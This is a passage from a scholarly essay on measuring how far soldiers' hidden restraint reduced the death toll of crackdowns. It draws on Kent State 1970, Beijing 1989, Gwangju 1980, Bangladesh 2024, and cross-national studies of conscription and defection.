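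Film can show the angle of a rifle, and a sound recording lets researchers count shots without relying on anyone's memory. But cameras rarely cover the whole firing line, and echoes can make one shot sound like two. Comparing the recorded shots with the ammunition used and the number of shots soldiers admit to firing can reveal these errors. If a recording contains 60 shots and soldiers admit to 40, the 20 they left out may well include more shots aimed at people than the 40 do.

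### Kent State as an exercise in bounds

On 4 May 1970, members of the Ohio National Guard, a part-time military force, fired on students at Kent State University after a protest against the Vietnam War and the Guard's presence on campus. According to Lewis and Hensley's *The May 4 Shootings at Kent State University*, 28 of more than 70 guardsmen fired 61 to 67 shots in 13 seconds. They hit thirteen students and killed four. Lewis and Hensley write that many guardsmen fired into the air or the ground and that a small portion fired directly into the crowd.

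Investigators never established that anyone gave an order to fire, so we can't use the case to measure disobedience. It still helps set bounds because the numbers of shots and victims are fairly well known. The calculation below estimates what would have happened if the guardsmen had aimed every shot at people.

Take the figure of 67 shots, which National Park Service's *May 4, 1970, Kent State Shootings Site* (2016) also gives, and assume that a separate aimed bullet hit each victim. The guardsmen then aimed at least 13 shots at people and at most 67. If A is the number of aimed shots, each one killed 4 ÷ A people on average, and 67 aimed shots would have killed

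67 × 4 ÷ A

That is 4 deaths if A is 67 and about 21 if A is 13. The lethality reduction is 1 − A ÷ 67, so it lies between zero and about 81 percent.

Where the true figure falls depends on how often an aimed shot hit somebody:

| Share of aimed shots that hit | Shots aimed at people | Deaths if all 67 had been aimed | Lethality reduction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 13 | 20.6 | 81% |
| 50% | 26 | 10.3 | 61% |
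| 25% | 52 | 5.2 | 22% |
| 19% | 67 | 4.0 | 0% |

The upper bound requires every aimed bullet to hit, which is hard to believe. According to the distances in the President's Commission on Campus Unrest's *On the Kent State Tragedy* (1970), ten of the thirteen victims were at least 75 yards away, and all four who died were at least 85 yards away. Testing how often similar troops hit targets at those distances under stress would narrow the bounds. The number of shots matters less, since the upper bound is 79 percent with 61 shots instead of 81. The estimate of 21 deaths also assumes that 4 of every 13 people hit would have died, a proportion based on very few victims.

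The guardsmen's own statements seem to offer a way to choose a figure within the bounds. *Richard M. Nixon's Speech of Thursday, April 30, 1970* (Payne, 1997) reprints the Justice Department's summary of the FBI's reports. According to the summary, at least 29 guardsmen fired at least 54 shots. Twenty-four said they had fired into the air, into the ground or otherwise not at students. The other five admitted firing a total of eight shots into the crowd or at a particular student. If everyone told the truth, 46 of the 54 shots, or 85 percent, were not aimed at people.

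If each bullet hit only one person, eight aimed bullets could account for at most eight of the thirteen people hit, leaving at least five unexplained. With at least 13 of the 54 shots aimed, the reduction could be at most 76 percent, compared with the 85 percent that the statements imply.

Some shots that were not aimed at people may have hit them anyway. According to the commission, a ricochet apparently hit one student, James Russell, while the Justice Department suggested he was hit by birdshot from a shotgun. A single bullet may also have hit more than one person. In *Blood of Isaac*, an online book very hostile to the Guard, Thomas says that a bullet from the M-1 rifles most guardsmen carried could pass through twelve people. But the victims stood between 20 and 250 yards from the firing line, in different directions, so this is unlikely to account for all five.

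There is better evidence that some men concealed shots. A sergeant said that guardsman William Herschler had fired all eight rounds in his clip into the crowd. Herschler was not among the five who admitted firing into the crowd, but in an ambulance he kept saying that he had "shot two teenagers". His eight rounds would raise the number of aimed shots from 8 to 16, enough to account for all thirteen victims. The FBI also had four spent pistol cartridges from a weapon that did not belong to anyone who admitted firing.

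The guardsmen may have agreed on what to tell investigators. An unnamed guardsman told newspaper reporters that he had fired into the crowd and that the men had decided to say their lives were in danger. A source on the commission told The New York Review of Books that about thirty guardsmen had described that danger to the FBI in almost identical words. This evidence is about why they fired, not where they aimed, but it makes their other claims less reliable. Photographs contradict the Guard's commander, General Robert Canterbury, who testified that the closest students were within four or five yards. The commission found at least 20 yards of open space in the direction of fire.

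Statements from the first minutes after a shooting may be more candid, because the men have had less time to compare stories. Thomas recounts that when a chaplain asked guardsmen whether they had fired "up or down", the first man replied, "Right down the gulley." A captain's driver said that he had fired over the students' heads, but the captain was not sure this was true. Early interviews can also leave gaps. A lieutenant with the same task as the chaplain found that many men were too upset to answer.

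Even truthful guardsmen would be hard to sort into those who held back and those who did not. Sergeant Lawrence Shafer said that he fired once into the air, shot a student who was making an obscene gesture, and then fired three more times into the air. A count of shooters would include him among those who fired at people, but a count of shots would record four of his five as fired into the air. *Affidavit of Donald S. Mackenzie*, a statement by the most distant victim, describes a guardsman who turned and fired with his rifle at his hip. Such a shot is not carefully aimed, but that does not mean the guardsman was trying to spare anyone.

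The commission concluded that the weight of the evidence indicated that no one gave an order to fire, by word or gesture. But some guardsmen who shot high may have been following instructions. An officer had told one company beforehand that if anyone fired, it would be a single man shooting into the air. A sergeant said that once the shooting began, he ordered his men to "fire over their heads". The closest example of hidden restraint was Sergeant Robert James, who assumed he had been ordered to fire and shot once into the air. When he saw others firing into the crowd, he ejected his remaining seven rounds so that he could not fire again.

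The choice of order also determines whether the guardsmen who never fired belong in the calculation. If all 70 or so had been ordered to shoot at the crowd, and each had fired as often as the 28 did on average, they would have fired about 168 shots, and the upper bound would rise to 92 percent. If there was no order to shoot, the full-obedience toll would be zero, and the lethality reduction could not be calculated.

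## Comparing units within one crackdown

Researchers can go through the Kent State shooting almost shot by shot because only 28 men fired. When thousands of troops take part, comparing whole units is more practical. If one battalion held back and a similar one obeyed, the number of people the second killed indicates how many the first would have killed had it obeyed.

Suppose a northern and a southern battalion, each of 500 men, receive the same order and face similar crowds at similar junctions for two hours. The northern battalion kills 4 people and the southern battalion kills 20. If the southern battalion obeyed fully, the northern one would also have killed 20 had it done the same, so non-compliance reduced its lethality by 1 − 4 ÷ 20, or 80 percent. When units differ in size or in time spent facing the crowd, researchers can compare deaths per soldier per hour.

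### What has to match

The units being compared have to have received the same orders at the same time, and their officers have to have understood them the same way. They also have to be equipped alike, since a battalion with shields and tear gas may be able to clear a junction without shooting. The crowds they face should be about the same size and behave in the same way, and the soldiers should shoot about equally well. The researcher also needs evidence of reluctance other than a low death toll, such as where the conscripts grew up or what their officers said beforehand, because using the death toll to show both the reluctance and its effect would be circular.

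Governments bias the comparison when they send the troops they trust to the most dangerous places. If the southern junction is on the road to the presidential palace, its crowd may be larger and more determined. An obedient battalion at the northern junction might then have killed only 10 people, which would lower the estimate from 80 to 60 percent.

Deaths are also hard to assign to a unit because friends carry bodies away, wounded people die in distant hospitals, and several forces may fire into one crowd. If police shot 8 of the 20 people who died at the southern junction, the battalion there killed 12 and the estimate is 67 percent. Orders can also differ in secret. For example, a general might telephone the northern colonel and tell him to fire into the air.

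The battalions can also affect each other. Suppose the northern battalion lets protesters through to the southern junction, where their arrival leads to 6 of the 20 deaths. Had the northern battalion obeyed, each battalion would have killed 14 people, or 28 in all. The actual total was 24, so restraint prevented 14 percent of the deaths. A researcher who used the southern toll of 20 as the standard for both battalions would expect 40 deaths and conclude that restraint prevented 40 percent of them.

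Two battalions are a very small sample, however many soldiers they contain, because each colonel may decide whether his men shoot, leaving the researcher with only two decisions to compare.

### Beijing, June 1989

In the spring of 1989, student protesters occupied Tiananmen Square in Beijing. China's paramount leader, Deng Xiaoping, decided on 17 May to impose martial law. Troops tried to enter the city on 20 May, but residents blocked them and commanders withdrew them. On 3 June the troops advanced again, with orders to take the square by early the next day. *Foreword to ‘The Martial Law Troops of June Fourth’* (Wu 2017) lists units from fourteen group armies, an airborne corps and several other formations, over 200,000 troops in all. Beijing looks ideal for comparing units because so many were in the same city on the same night.

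The death toll is uncertain, and none of the totals below shows how many people each unit killed. *Tales of Army Discord Show Tiananmen Square in a New Light* (Jacobs and Buckley, 2014) reports a government estimate of 300 deaths, many of them soldiers, and other estimates that range from hundreds of civilians to more than 1,000. A report attributed to the Chinese authorities gives 218 civilians and 23 soldiers and armed police, while some estimates reach about 2,600. The Tiananmen Mothers, a group of victims' relatives, had verified 202 names by 2016, according to *The Historian of the Tiananmen Movement and the June Fourth Massacre* (China Change, 2016), an interview with the historian Wu Renhua. A private group working on a forbidden subject is unlikely to have found nearly every victim, so the figure of 218 civilians is probably too low.

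### General Xu and the 38th Group Army

On 18 May, senior officers in Beijing ordered Xu Qinxian, commander of the elite 38th Group Army, to send troops into the city. He told them in person that he objected. Small Wars Journal's *Leaked Top Secret PLA Court-Martial* (2025) dates his court-martial to 17 March 1990, based on a video of the trial. Human Rights in China's *Trial Transcript of General Xu Qinxian* (2025) reports that the six-hour recording appeared online on 25 November 2025.

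In the English version of the video, Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025), Xu recalls that the order called for 15,000 men and 200 to 300 armoured vehicles by 20 May. When he asked what "other weapons" meant, a superior said it meant heavy machine guns. Xu told the court that he thought the unit should carry out the order but that he was personally unwilling to take part. He had telephoned the order to his army's political commissar.

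Xu also changed his mind, according to Torigian (2026) in *Obedience, Ambiguity, and Punishment*. Fellow officers persuaded him the next day to lead the army after all, and he began giving instructions for the move. None of them knew that Yang Shangkun, a vice chairman of the commission that ran the armed forces, had decided the previous night to remove Xu. Xu had a reason to play down his defiance in court, and Torigian suspects he may have done so on some points. But the prosecution accepted that he had passed on the order, arguing only that he did so under pressure.

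Xu refused openly, so his refusal does not belong in an estimate of hidden non-compliance. It also came more than two weeks before the killing. He refused to enforce martial law with armed troops, and nobody had yet ordered those troops to shoot. Wu told Jacobs and Buckley that leaders approved live fire at about 9:30 or 10 p.m. on 3 June. The order was oral, did not make clear whether soldiers should shoot into the air or into the crowd, and probably did not reach every unit.

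The 38th set off for Beijing on 20 May without Xu. Its officers later had to condemn him and pledge obedience at meetings. On the night of 3 June, the army advanced from the west through Muxidi, a neighbourhood where residents put up some of the fiercest resistance. Wang Yongli, who rode with the 38th, told Jacobs and Buckley that civilians threw bricks and bottles and attacked vehicles with iron bars. The soldiers first shot into the air and later into the crowd, although "no one said to shoot". Because the order was vague, the shots into the air could have been restraint, ordinary warnings or what some officer wanted.

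### What the contrast with the 28th supports

The 28th Group Army behaved very differently. Wu told China Change that its commander, He Yanran, and its political commissar, Zhang Mingchun, offered passive resistance. The army later demoted both men and removed them from combat forces. They did not announce a refusal as Xu had, but their superiors could see that the column had stopped, so their restraint seems to have been only partly hidden.

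The units' different arrival times undermine the comparison. The 28th reached Muxidi on the morning of 4 June, hours after the 38th had shot its way through. The night's killing had left residents angrier than when the 38th arrived, and they burned many of the 28th's vehicles. The 28th's task was also less urgent, because other troops already held the square.

If the 28th killed nobody, a direct comparison with the 38th gives a lethality reduction of 100 percent, whether the 38th killed fifty people or a thousand. The comparison assumes that an obedient 28th would have killed as many people as the 38th did, but with the square already taken, it might have killed very few.

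A rough calculation for the whole city is possible if the 28th would have killed somewhere between nobody and as many people as the 38th. Let s be the 38th's share of all deaths. The 28th's restraint then reduced the city's toll by between zero and

s ÷ (1 + s)

The upper limit is 20 percent if the 38th caused a quarter of the deaths, 33 percent if it caused half and 50 percent if it caused all of them. The disputed death toll affects only the number of lives. If the 38th caused half the deaths, the upper limit is 109 lives for a toll of 218 and 1,300 for a toll of 2,600. These limits could be too low, because an obedient army facing the angrier crowd of 4 June might have killed more people than the 38th had. The contrast therefore supports no useful estimate of the effect of hidden non-compliance, and an unknown part of the restraint was open rather than hidden.

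Two parts of the 1st Tank Division provide a closer match. According to Wu's interview, the division's chief of staff led a spearhead of one tank regiment and one regiment of armoured infantry. His troops shot dead a student who tried to block them, and three of his tanks took part in the killings at Liubukou, where Wu saw tanks crush students. Wu puts the number crushed at eleven. The division's commander and political commissar followed with two more tank regiments and an artillery regiment. They stopped when residents blocked their way, did not reach the square until 5 June, and took no part in the massacre.

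These columns belonged to the same division and were heading for the same place. But Wu describes the chief of staff as eager to carry out orders, so the most willing officer may have ended up at the front, where the work was most dangerous. Whether the other column's restraint was hidden depends on what its leaders told their superiors about the delay. The spearhead's victims are also hard to assign to a larger formation, because Wu places the division under the 38th Group Army in the interview but under the Tianjin Garrison in his foreword. A researcher who followed the interview would add these victims to the 38th's toll.

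The clearest case of hidden restraint in Beijing was that of Xu Feng, who commanded the 116th Division of the 39th Group Army. Li Xiaoming, a radar operator in the division, told Jacobs and Buckley that after Xu Feng learned of the bloodshed, he kept his troops in the quieter eastern suburbs and pretended that the radio had failed. Li remembered frantic calls about where the division was. This case belongs in the estimate, but nobody knows how many people the division would have killed if it had advanced towards the square.

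### What Xu's replacement shows about compensation

Xu Qinxian's superiors replaced him within a day of his refusal, and his army, the 38th, went on to kill people on the road to the square. If his refusal would otherwise have prevented some of those deaths, compensation offset most or all of that reduction, which puts c at or near 1.

It may even have been above 1. Xu's former driver, Liu Jianguo, said in Radio Free Asia's *Former PLA Military Driver Recalls 38th Army Commander's Massacre Rebellion* that the new leadership carried out the crackdown "with particular resolve", and that the army's officers worried about the consequences of Xu's rebellion and about losing their chance of medals. If that made them more violent, Xu's refusal led to more deaths. But Liu is a single witness, and he remembered officers bringing a battle plan to Xu's hospital ward, while the court heard that Xu went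 to headquarters to receive his orders. It is also unclear whether the 38th would have killed fewer people under Xu, who had agreed to lead it by the time he learned of his removal.

Xu Feng's superiors had less chance to respond because they did not know why the 116th was silent, and they punished him only afterwards. Hiding his disobedience kept him from being replaced as Xu Qinxian was after his refusal, but other units could still make up for the 116th's absence. Leaders wanted the square whatever the consequences, and they could continue the operation until some unit took it. If the 116th's absence left more of the fighting to others, deaths elsewhere in the city may have offset some of the deaths it prevented.

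### Gwangju, May 1980

In May 1980, South Korea's military rulers sent paratroopers to crush protests in the southern city of Gwangju. The paratroopers beat and bayoneted people and, on 21 May, fired on a crowd outside the provincial hall. About 165 civilians died, according to official counts. The provincial police, by contrast, tried to avoid bloodshed. Their chief, Ahn Byung-ha, refused to have them use guns against the protesters. The authorities dismissed him, and interrogators tortured him.

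Ahn refused openly and his officers followed his instructions, so neither counts as hidden restraint. The police also had batons and tear gas while the paratroopers had assault rifles, so the police would probably have killed fewer people even if both had been equally willing.

The army's 31st Division, which was responsible for the region, is a better comparison because its weapons were more like the paratroopers'. Its commander, Chung Ung, formally controlled the paratroopers at first. He also opposed the harsh methods openly, and the army then moved control of the paratroopers to another headquarters. The division did not carry out the main assaults in the city centre, so its lower toll partly reflects the work it was given. Some of its soldiers may have secretly held back, but comparing the units cannot separate the effect of their choices from the effects of Chung's choices and the different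 tasks.

### Bangladesh, July and August 2024

Student protests over government job quotas in Bangladesh grew into an uprising that forced out Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina on 5 August 2024. The main source on the killings is *Human Rights Violations and Abuses related to the Protests* (2025), by the United Nations human rights office (OHCHR). OHCHR estimated that as many as 1,400 people died, and found that the police and two paramilitary forces, the Rapid Action Battalion (RAB) and Border Guard Bangladesh (BGB), repeatedly fired on crowds. The government had also deployed 27,000 soldiers, but OHCHR documented only three incidents in which the army deliberately shot at protesters, with at least one unlawful killing.

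Comparing these numbers directly probably overstates the effect of the army's restraint. It implies that restraint prevented nearly all the deaths the army could have caused, but the army arrived only on 20 July, after roughly 400 people had died on 18 and 19 July. The army's low count may also be incomplete, since the army gave OHCHR none of the information requested and witnesses were afraid to discuss it.

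The weapons evidence cannot fully identify which forces caused the deaths. Forensic doctors in Dhaka examined 130 deaths and attributed 66 percent to military rifles and 12 percent to shotguns with metal pellets. If that sample is typical, rifles caused about 920 of the 1,400 deaths and shotguns about 170. Police and Ansar, an auxiliary force, commonly used the shotguns, which narrows down who caused those deaths. But soldiers, paramilitaries and police all carried rifles of the same calibre.

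The forces also had different tasks and faced different crowds. When the government cleared the highway at Jatrabari on 20 and 21 July, police and RAB advanced and shot at protesters. Soldiers followed and protected both forces from counterattack, which helped make the killing possible without the soldiers having to fire. UN Geneva's *Bangladesh protests probe reveals top leaders led brutal repression* (2025) gives the police's count of 44 officers killed between 1 July and 15 August. Protesters were often much friendlier to the army. At Jamuna Future Park on 5 August, some thought soldiers had come to protect them, until the soldiers opened fire.

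Orders to the police and paramilitaries are partly known. Officials told the BGB to use "maximum force", and police commanders at Jatrabari had orders to clear the road "at all costs". The BGB told OHCHR that its men had fired only warning shots and caused no casualties, but witnesses and an intelligence report contradicted this. OHCHR could not establish what orders on lethal force the leadership had given the army, so researchers cannot say how much of the army's restraint was disobedience.

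Some of the restraint looks hidden. OHCHR describes "tacit resistance" among officers and troops. One mid-level commander told his officers to shoot only at "miscreants", a word vague enough to let them hold back while appearing to obey. If he chose it for that purpose, his restraint belongs in the estimate. The officers who told the army chief on 3 August that they did not want to shoot were objecting openly.

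The army's conduct on 5 August is harder to classify. The night before, the army chief and other officials assured Hasina that they could hold Dhaka. Soldiers and border guards were to block a mass march, by force if necessary, but in the morning they largely stood by. One official testified that the army had not deployed the forces it had promised, and another that the border guards let 10,000 to 15,000 protesters an hour through their entry points. In the late morning, the army chief told Hasina that his troops could not stop the crowd. If he had already decided to let the marchers pass, his non-compliance was hidden from her for a few hours, but soldiers who stood by on his instructions were obeying him.

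Police kept shooting, and close to 400 people died that day. The police may have acted differently from the army partly because they knew less, so their shooting does not prove that they were more willing to kill. One police commander said that the army had known since early that day that Hasina had fallen, while the police had not.

A smaller comparison comes from Jatrabari police station on the same afternoon. Soldiers briefly calmed a confrontation between police and protesters, then left. Soon afterwards the police came out shooting and killed several unarmed people. Because the place and the police were the same before and after the soldiers left, this comparison is better matched than one between the army and the police as a whole. It suggests that the soldiers' presence saved lives by protecting people, not because the soldiers secretly held back their own fire.

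### Records that would make a comparison convincing

Researchers would first need the orders sent to each unit and the time each one arrived. Bangladesh's police gave OHCHR the reference numbers and dates of scores of documents, but not their contents. Radio logs and interviews with the people who passed orders on orally would help.

Unit positions are sometimes easier to recover. In 1990 the Chinese army published *One Day During the Martial Law*, in which more than 100 participants described what they had done, but withdrew it within about a month. Wu used the book to trace units through the city, and told China Change that such official accounts are very accurate about times and places, even where they conceal or distort other details. But by 2016 only two of the 200,000 troops had spoken publicly under their own names.

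Ammunition returns, which record the rounds a unit received and returned, can show how it held back. If the northern and southern battalions in the invented example each fired 3,000 rounds, the northern battalion's low toll suggests that its soldiers aimed high, aimed badly or fired warning shots. If the northern battalion fired only 300, most of the difference came from shooting less. Depot stocks and, as at Jackson State, spent cartridges can expose false returns. RAB told OHCHR that its helicopters had dropped 738 tear gas shells, 190 sound grenades and 557 stun grenades but that nobody had fired a rifle or shotgun from them. Witnesses disagreed about whether anyone had fired guns from the helicopters, and OHCHR could not settle the matter.

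Hospital admission records should give the time, the type of wound and the place where the person was shot. A list of Beijing victims from Human Rights in China includes Lu Chunlin, a graduate student whom troops shot at Muxidi on the night of 3 June. With enough entries like his, researchers could match deaths to the routes and arrival times of different armies. But hospital records can have large gaps. Bangladesh's health ministry recorded 841 deaths, and an intelligence agency named another 314 people it said were missing from the ministry's data. One man with a rifle wound in his foot left hospital with a paper that mentioned only a "soft tissue injury".

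Even complete records would not solve the problem that governments choose which troops to send where. The strongest comparison would come from a crackdown in which a duty roster drawn up before the protests determined each unit's position, so that the government could not put its most willing troops in front of the largest crowds.

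## Comparing countries and protest campaigns

Comparing countries gives researchers far more commanders' decisions to study than a single crackdown, which involves only a handful however many troops take part. Some armies are probably less willing than others to shoot civilians. If so, their crackdowns should kill fewer people when the orders, crowds and weapons are similar. The effects of bad aim and luck should partly even out over many crackdowns.

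This comparison measures differences in restraint between armies rather than the total amount of restraint. In a hypothetical example, crackdowns by conscript armies kill 10 people on average, and similar crackdowns by volunteer armies kill 20. If the volunteers obeyed fully, the conscripts' restraint reduced deaths by 50 percent. But if the volunteers' restraint prevented 20 percent of deaths, the toll under full obedience would have been 25, and the conscripts' restraint reduced deaths by 60 percent. If every army held back equally, the comparison would show no effect, however many lives that restraint saved.

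### Whether conscripts shoot less

Researchers have no direct measure of how willing each army is to shoot, so they use characteristics they can look up. One theory is that soldiers are more reluctant to shoot protesters when the social distance between them is small, as when the soldiers come from the same neighbourhoods and expect to go back there. Conscription should reduce this distance because it brings ordinary civilians into the army for a short time.

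Johnson and Margulies (2025), in *Divided loyalty*, tested this theory with daily data, whereas most earlier research had looked at whole protest campaigns. They identified more than 36,000 protest-days in 168 countries between 1997 and 2015, or about eleven per country per year, and coded whether and how soldiers responded. They also separated conscription from the military participation rate, the share of the population that serves in the armed forces. The two can differ widely, since one country may conscript a few thousand people a year by lottery while another has a huge army of volunteers.

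Johnson and Margulies found no evidence that conscription made soldiers less likely to use violence, and only weak evidence that a higher participation rate did. Governments with conscription were more likely to deploy soldiers against protests.

These results concern how likely soldiers were to use violence, not how many people they killed. A platoon has used force whether it fires over a crowd or into it. The study is therefore good evidence against the idea that conscripts generally refuse to use force, but weak evidence about whether they shoot to miss.

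The finding about deployment also complicates the comparison. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 protests. One sends conscripts to 100 of them, the other sends volunteers to 50, and soldiers in both countries use violence in a fifth of deployments. Conscripts then use violence at 20 protests and volunteers at 10, so a researcher who compares all protests will find conscripts twice as violent. A researcher who compares only deployments will find no difference, but that can be misleading too. If the 50 additional deployments were to calm protests, where any soldiers would have used less force, equal rates would mean that conscripts were more violent than volunteers in the same situation. If the additional protests were unusually tense, equal rates would hide some restraint by the conscripts.

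The 36,000 protest-days also contain less information about conscription than 36,000 independent observations would. Countries rarely change how they recruit soldiers, so nearly every protest-day in a country has the same value for conscription. Those days also share the country's police, press and politics.

### Why activists expect conscripts to refuse

Protesters seem to believe the theory that Johnson and Margulies could not confirm. In *Military Conscription and Nonviolent Resistance*, Cebul and Grewal (2022) quote the Tunisian activist Yassine Ayari, who was confident in 2011 that the army would not intervene. He described its soldiers as ordinary citizens from working-class districts, chosen by raffle to serve for just a year.

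Cebul and Grewal used an online survey experiment during Algeria's mass protests of 2019 to test whether other people reason this way. They reminded some respondents that the Algerian army consists largely of conscripts. The reminder made people expect less repression and say they were more willing to protest. It also led them to distinguish between officers, who they thought might want to defend the regime, and conscripts, who they thought would identify with the protesters and resist orders to repress them.

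Cebul and Grewal then compared countries from 1945 to 2013. Conscription roughly doubled the likelihood that a nonviolent campaign would begin in a given country and year, even after they controlled for other influences on recruitment and protest. Countries with conscription also had larger protests and more defections.

Both studies can be right because they measure different things. Cebul and Grewal's experiment measured what civilians expected soldiers to do, while Johnson and Margulies coded what soldiers did. Activists who wrongly expect mercy will still protest. Activists may also understand what conscripts want but misjudge what they can do with an officer standing behind them. A conscript might shoot into the air, as Krad did in Douma, and an observer would still record that the soldiers opened fire.

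Activists' expectations can also hide real restraint by changing which protests take place. The following invented figures assume that conscripts kill half as many people as volunteers at every kind of protest:

| | Deaths at a small protest | Deaths at a large protest | Share of protests that are large | Average deaths |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Volunteers | 2 | 10 | 20% | 3.6 |
| Conscripts | 1 | 5 | 60% | 3.4 |

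Conscripts' restraint reduces deaths by 50 percent relative to volunteers facing the same crowd and orders, but average deaths per protest differ by only 6 percent because people who expect mercy turn out in larger numbers. If conscription also doubles the number of protests, conscripts will kill 680 people for every 360 that volunteers kill. Their restraint would still have saved lives at each protest, compared with volunteers in the same situation.

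Researchers call this problem selection, because the protests they can observe are not a random sample of those that might have happened. It can also arise at the other extreme, where an army is very willing to shoot. *Personalization of Power and Mass Uprisings in Dictatorships* found that major nonviolent uprisings were rarer against dictators with personalized security forces, a sign that their agents were loyal, but that those forces were more likely to repress the uprisings that did occur. People who rise up against such forces may be unusually desperate or well organized, so their uprisings are a poor guide to how the same forces would treat an ordinary march.

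Cebul and Grewal also concluded that conscription leaves regimes less able to repress popular uprisings. Johnson and Margulies have more direct evidence on that point, at least for ordinary protest-days. Conscripts might still be more likely to change sides in a long campaign that threatens the government, which would fit Cebul and Grewal's finding about defections. Neither study counted the deaths that conscripts caused or prevented.

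### Mass killings and visible defection

Defection is a more direct sign of unwillingness than conscription because it depends on what soldiers did rather than how they joined. *Nonviolent Resistance and Prevention of Mass Killings During Popular Uprisings* (Perkoski and Chenoweth, 2018) examines the relationship between defection and mass killings, defined as sustained events in which government-led forces intentionally kill at least 1,000 civilians who are not fighting. The data cover 308 campaigns between 1955 and 2013 with far-reaching aims, such as overthrowing a government, seceding or expelling an occupier.

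Governments committed mass killings during 92 of the 135 violent campaigns (68 percent) and 40 of the 173 nonviolent ones (23 percent). After controlling for the campaigns' goals and other factors, Perkoski and Chenoweth still found that mass killings were about a third as likely during nonviolent campaigns. They also found that nonviolent movements that won defections from the armed forces reduced the odds of mass killing by as much as 88 percent.

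The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so an 88 percent reduction in the odds is different from an 88 percent reduction in the probability. For the nonviolent campaigns, the odds of mass killing are 40 ÷ 133, or about 0.30. Reducing them by 88 percent gives 0.036. In this illustration, defections therefore reduce the probability of mass killing from 23 percent to about 3.5 percent.

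Perkoski and Chenoweth's report does not specify the baseline for the 88 percent reduction in odds, and the choice makes a large difference. If the baseline is violent campaigns, the starting probability is 68 percent, or odds of about 2.1. Reducing those odds by 88 percent gives a probability of about 20 percent, only slightly below the 23 percent for nonviolent campaigns in general. Most of the reduction could then reflect the difference between violent and nonviolent campaigns, with defections adding little.

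The 23 percent baseline is also slightly wrong for the first calculation, because it already includes nonviolent campaigns that won defections. If three in ten nonviolent campaigns won them, a 31 percent probability of mass killing without defections and 5 percent with them would fit both the overall figure and the 88 percent. About 52 nonviolent campaigns would then have had defections, and governments would have committed mass killings in only two or three of them, so reclassifying a couple of campaigns could change the estimate considerably.

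Even a precise estimate would not measure how much restraint reduced deaths, because the outcome is only whether the toll reached 1,000. Restraint that reduces a toll from 900 to 90, or from 50,000 to 5,000, does not change this outcome, but a reduction from 1,050 to 950 counts as preventing a mass killing. By this threshold, Gwangju was not a mass killing, and neither was Beijing if the official count of 218 civilians is right. The UN estimate for Bangladesh in 2024 would meet the threshold.

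### Whether defection reduces killing or killing causes defection

Perkoski and Chenoweth cite Serbia as a case where disloyalty prevented bloodshed. In October 2000, several hundred thousand people came to Belgrade to demand that Slobodan Milošević accept his election defeat. Members of the police and armed forces refused orders to fire. Many said they could not bring themselves to use force against fellow citizens who posed little threat. The student movement Otpor had sought such refusals by keeping its protests peaceful and befriending police and soldiers.

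But the police and soldiers in Belgrade could also see that Milošević was losing. Dworschak (2020), in *Jumping on the Bandwagon*, describes a common explanation of defection, that troops change sides once they expect the government to fall. A collapsing government may also be unable to organize a massacre. Its weakness could then cause both the defections and the low death toll, even if the defections saved nobody.

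Low violence may also cause defection. Where a government avoids killing, soldiers can talk to protesters without much danger, and an officer who changes sides is less likely to be shot for it. A researcher who finds defections alongside low death tolls could therefore mistake an effect of low violence for its cause.

In other countries, killing drives soldiers to defect. Perkoski and Chenoweth cite figures for Syria of 2,019 deaths between March and August 2011, 3,144 in the next five months and 8,195 between January and June 2012. Many of the defectors Human Rights Watch interviewed left because of what their units were doing. In cases like this, defections and high death tolls appear together in the data. A researcher who overlooks that the killing came first might conclude that defections do not save lives, or even that they lead to more deaths.

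Annual data make the order of events hard to determine. If soldiers kill 500 people in March and a brigade defects in October, a dataset with one row per campaign per year will record both in the same row. Comparing one year's defections with the next year's deaths would help, but not for a campaign that begins and ends within a year. Nonviolent campaigns succeed or fail about three times faster than violent ones on average, so this comparison would leave out many of the cases that matter most here.

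A different problem is that a model may fit past events well and still predict badly. Perkoski and Chenoweth partly addressed this by fitting their models to campaigns from 1970 to 1999 and testing the predictions on campaigns from 2000 to 2013. Military defection from a nonviolent campaign's opponents ranked ninth among the ten most useful predictors. But a useful predictor need not be a cause, and the two researchers caution against inferring causation from their results.

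Other influences on mass killing are large enough to make defections appear to reduce it even if they don't. Perkoski and Chenoweth found that the threat of mass killing was over 10 times greater for campaigns to remove a country's leaders than for campaigns over territory, and nearly 25 times greater when a foreign state supported only the dissidents. By comparison, an 88 percent reduction in the odds is about an eightfold difference. If defections are more common in campaigns without foreign backing, researchers who don't control for this well could attribute to soldiers' consciences an effect that came from the absence of foreign support.

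Perkoski and Chenoweth suggest that fear of defection discourages leaders from ordering massacres at all, and that leaders whose troops have recently carried one out have less reason to worry. A mass killing in the previous five years was their best predictor of another. This is consistent with fear of defection deterring orders, but a simpler explanation could also be that the same conflict or ruler continued.

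### What the datasets count as disloyalty

Hidden restraint barely appears in this evidence because the available datasets mostly record disloyalty that outsiders could see. One of the main sources is the Nonviolent and Violent Campaigns and Outcomes (NAVCO) dataset. Version 2.1, introduced in *Updating nonviolent campaigns* (Chenoweth and Shay, 2022), covers 389 campaigns from 1945 to 2013. For each year of a campaign, it records how many people took part, how the government repressed them and how members of the regime behaved.

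Chenoweth and Shay found that nonviolent campaigns suffered far fewer deaths per capita than armed ones. This measure avoids the threshold of 1,000, but if it counts deaths per participant, it also falls when more people take part. For example, the rate for 100 deaths among a million marchers is a hundredth of the rate for 100 deaths among 10,000 rebels, though soldiers killed the same number. The difference may also have nothing to do with soldiers' scruples, since troops who come under fire have other reasons to shoot.

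Dworschak used the earlier version, NAVCO 2.0, to study why security forces defect. In that version, a "security defection" means that part of the army, paramilitaries or police switched sides and openly supported the campaign. This definition excludes a regiment that secretly aimed over protesters' heads all year, as well as the 116th Division outside Beijing, which feigned a radio failure. Researchers who use this variable would count both as loyal, so any lives these units saved would make loyal forces look less lethal and defection look less beneficial.

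Even open defection is hard to record. Dworschak's data cover 928 campaign-years between 1981 and 2006, and 336 of them lack data on defection. Defections occurred in 22 percent of the rest, or about 130. The true share could therefore be anywhere from 14 percent, if none of the missing years had a defection, to 50 percent, if all of them did. Dworschak estimated the missing values by assuming they were missing at random, which is doubtful if secretive governments are better at concealing both defections and deaths.

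Researchers can also disagree about how to classify events that happened in public. Dworschak treats the Tunisian army in 2011 as a prime example of a military siding with protesters, but other scholars had counted it as loyal, a classification that Brooks and Pion-Berlin corrected. Reclassifying one army from "loyal" to "defected" matters in a sample with few defections.

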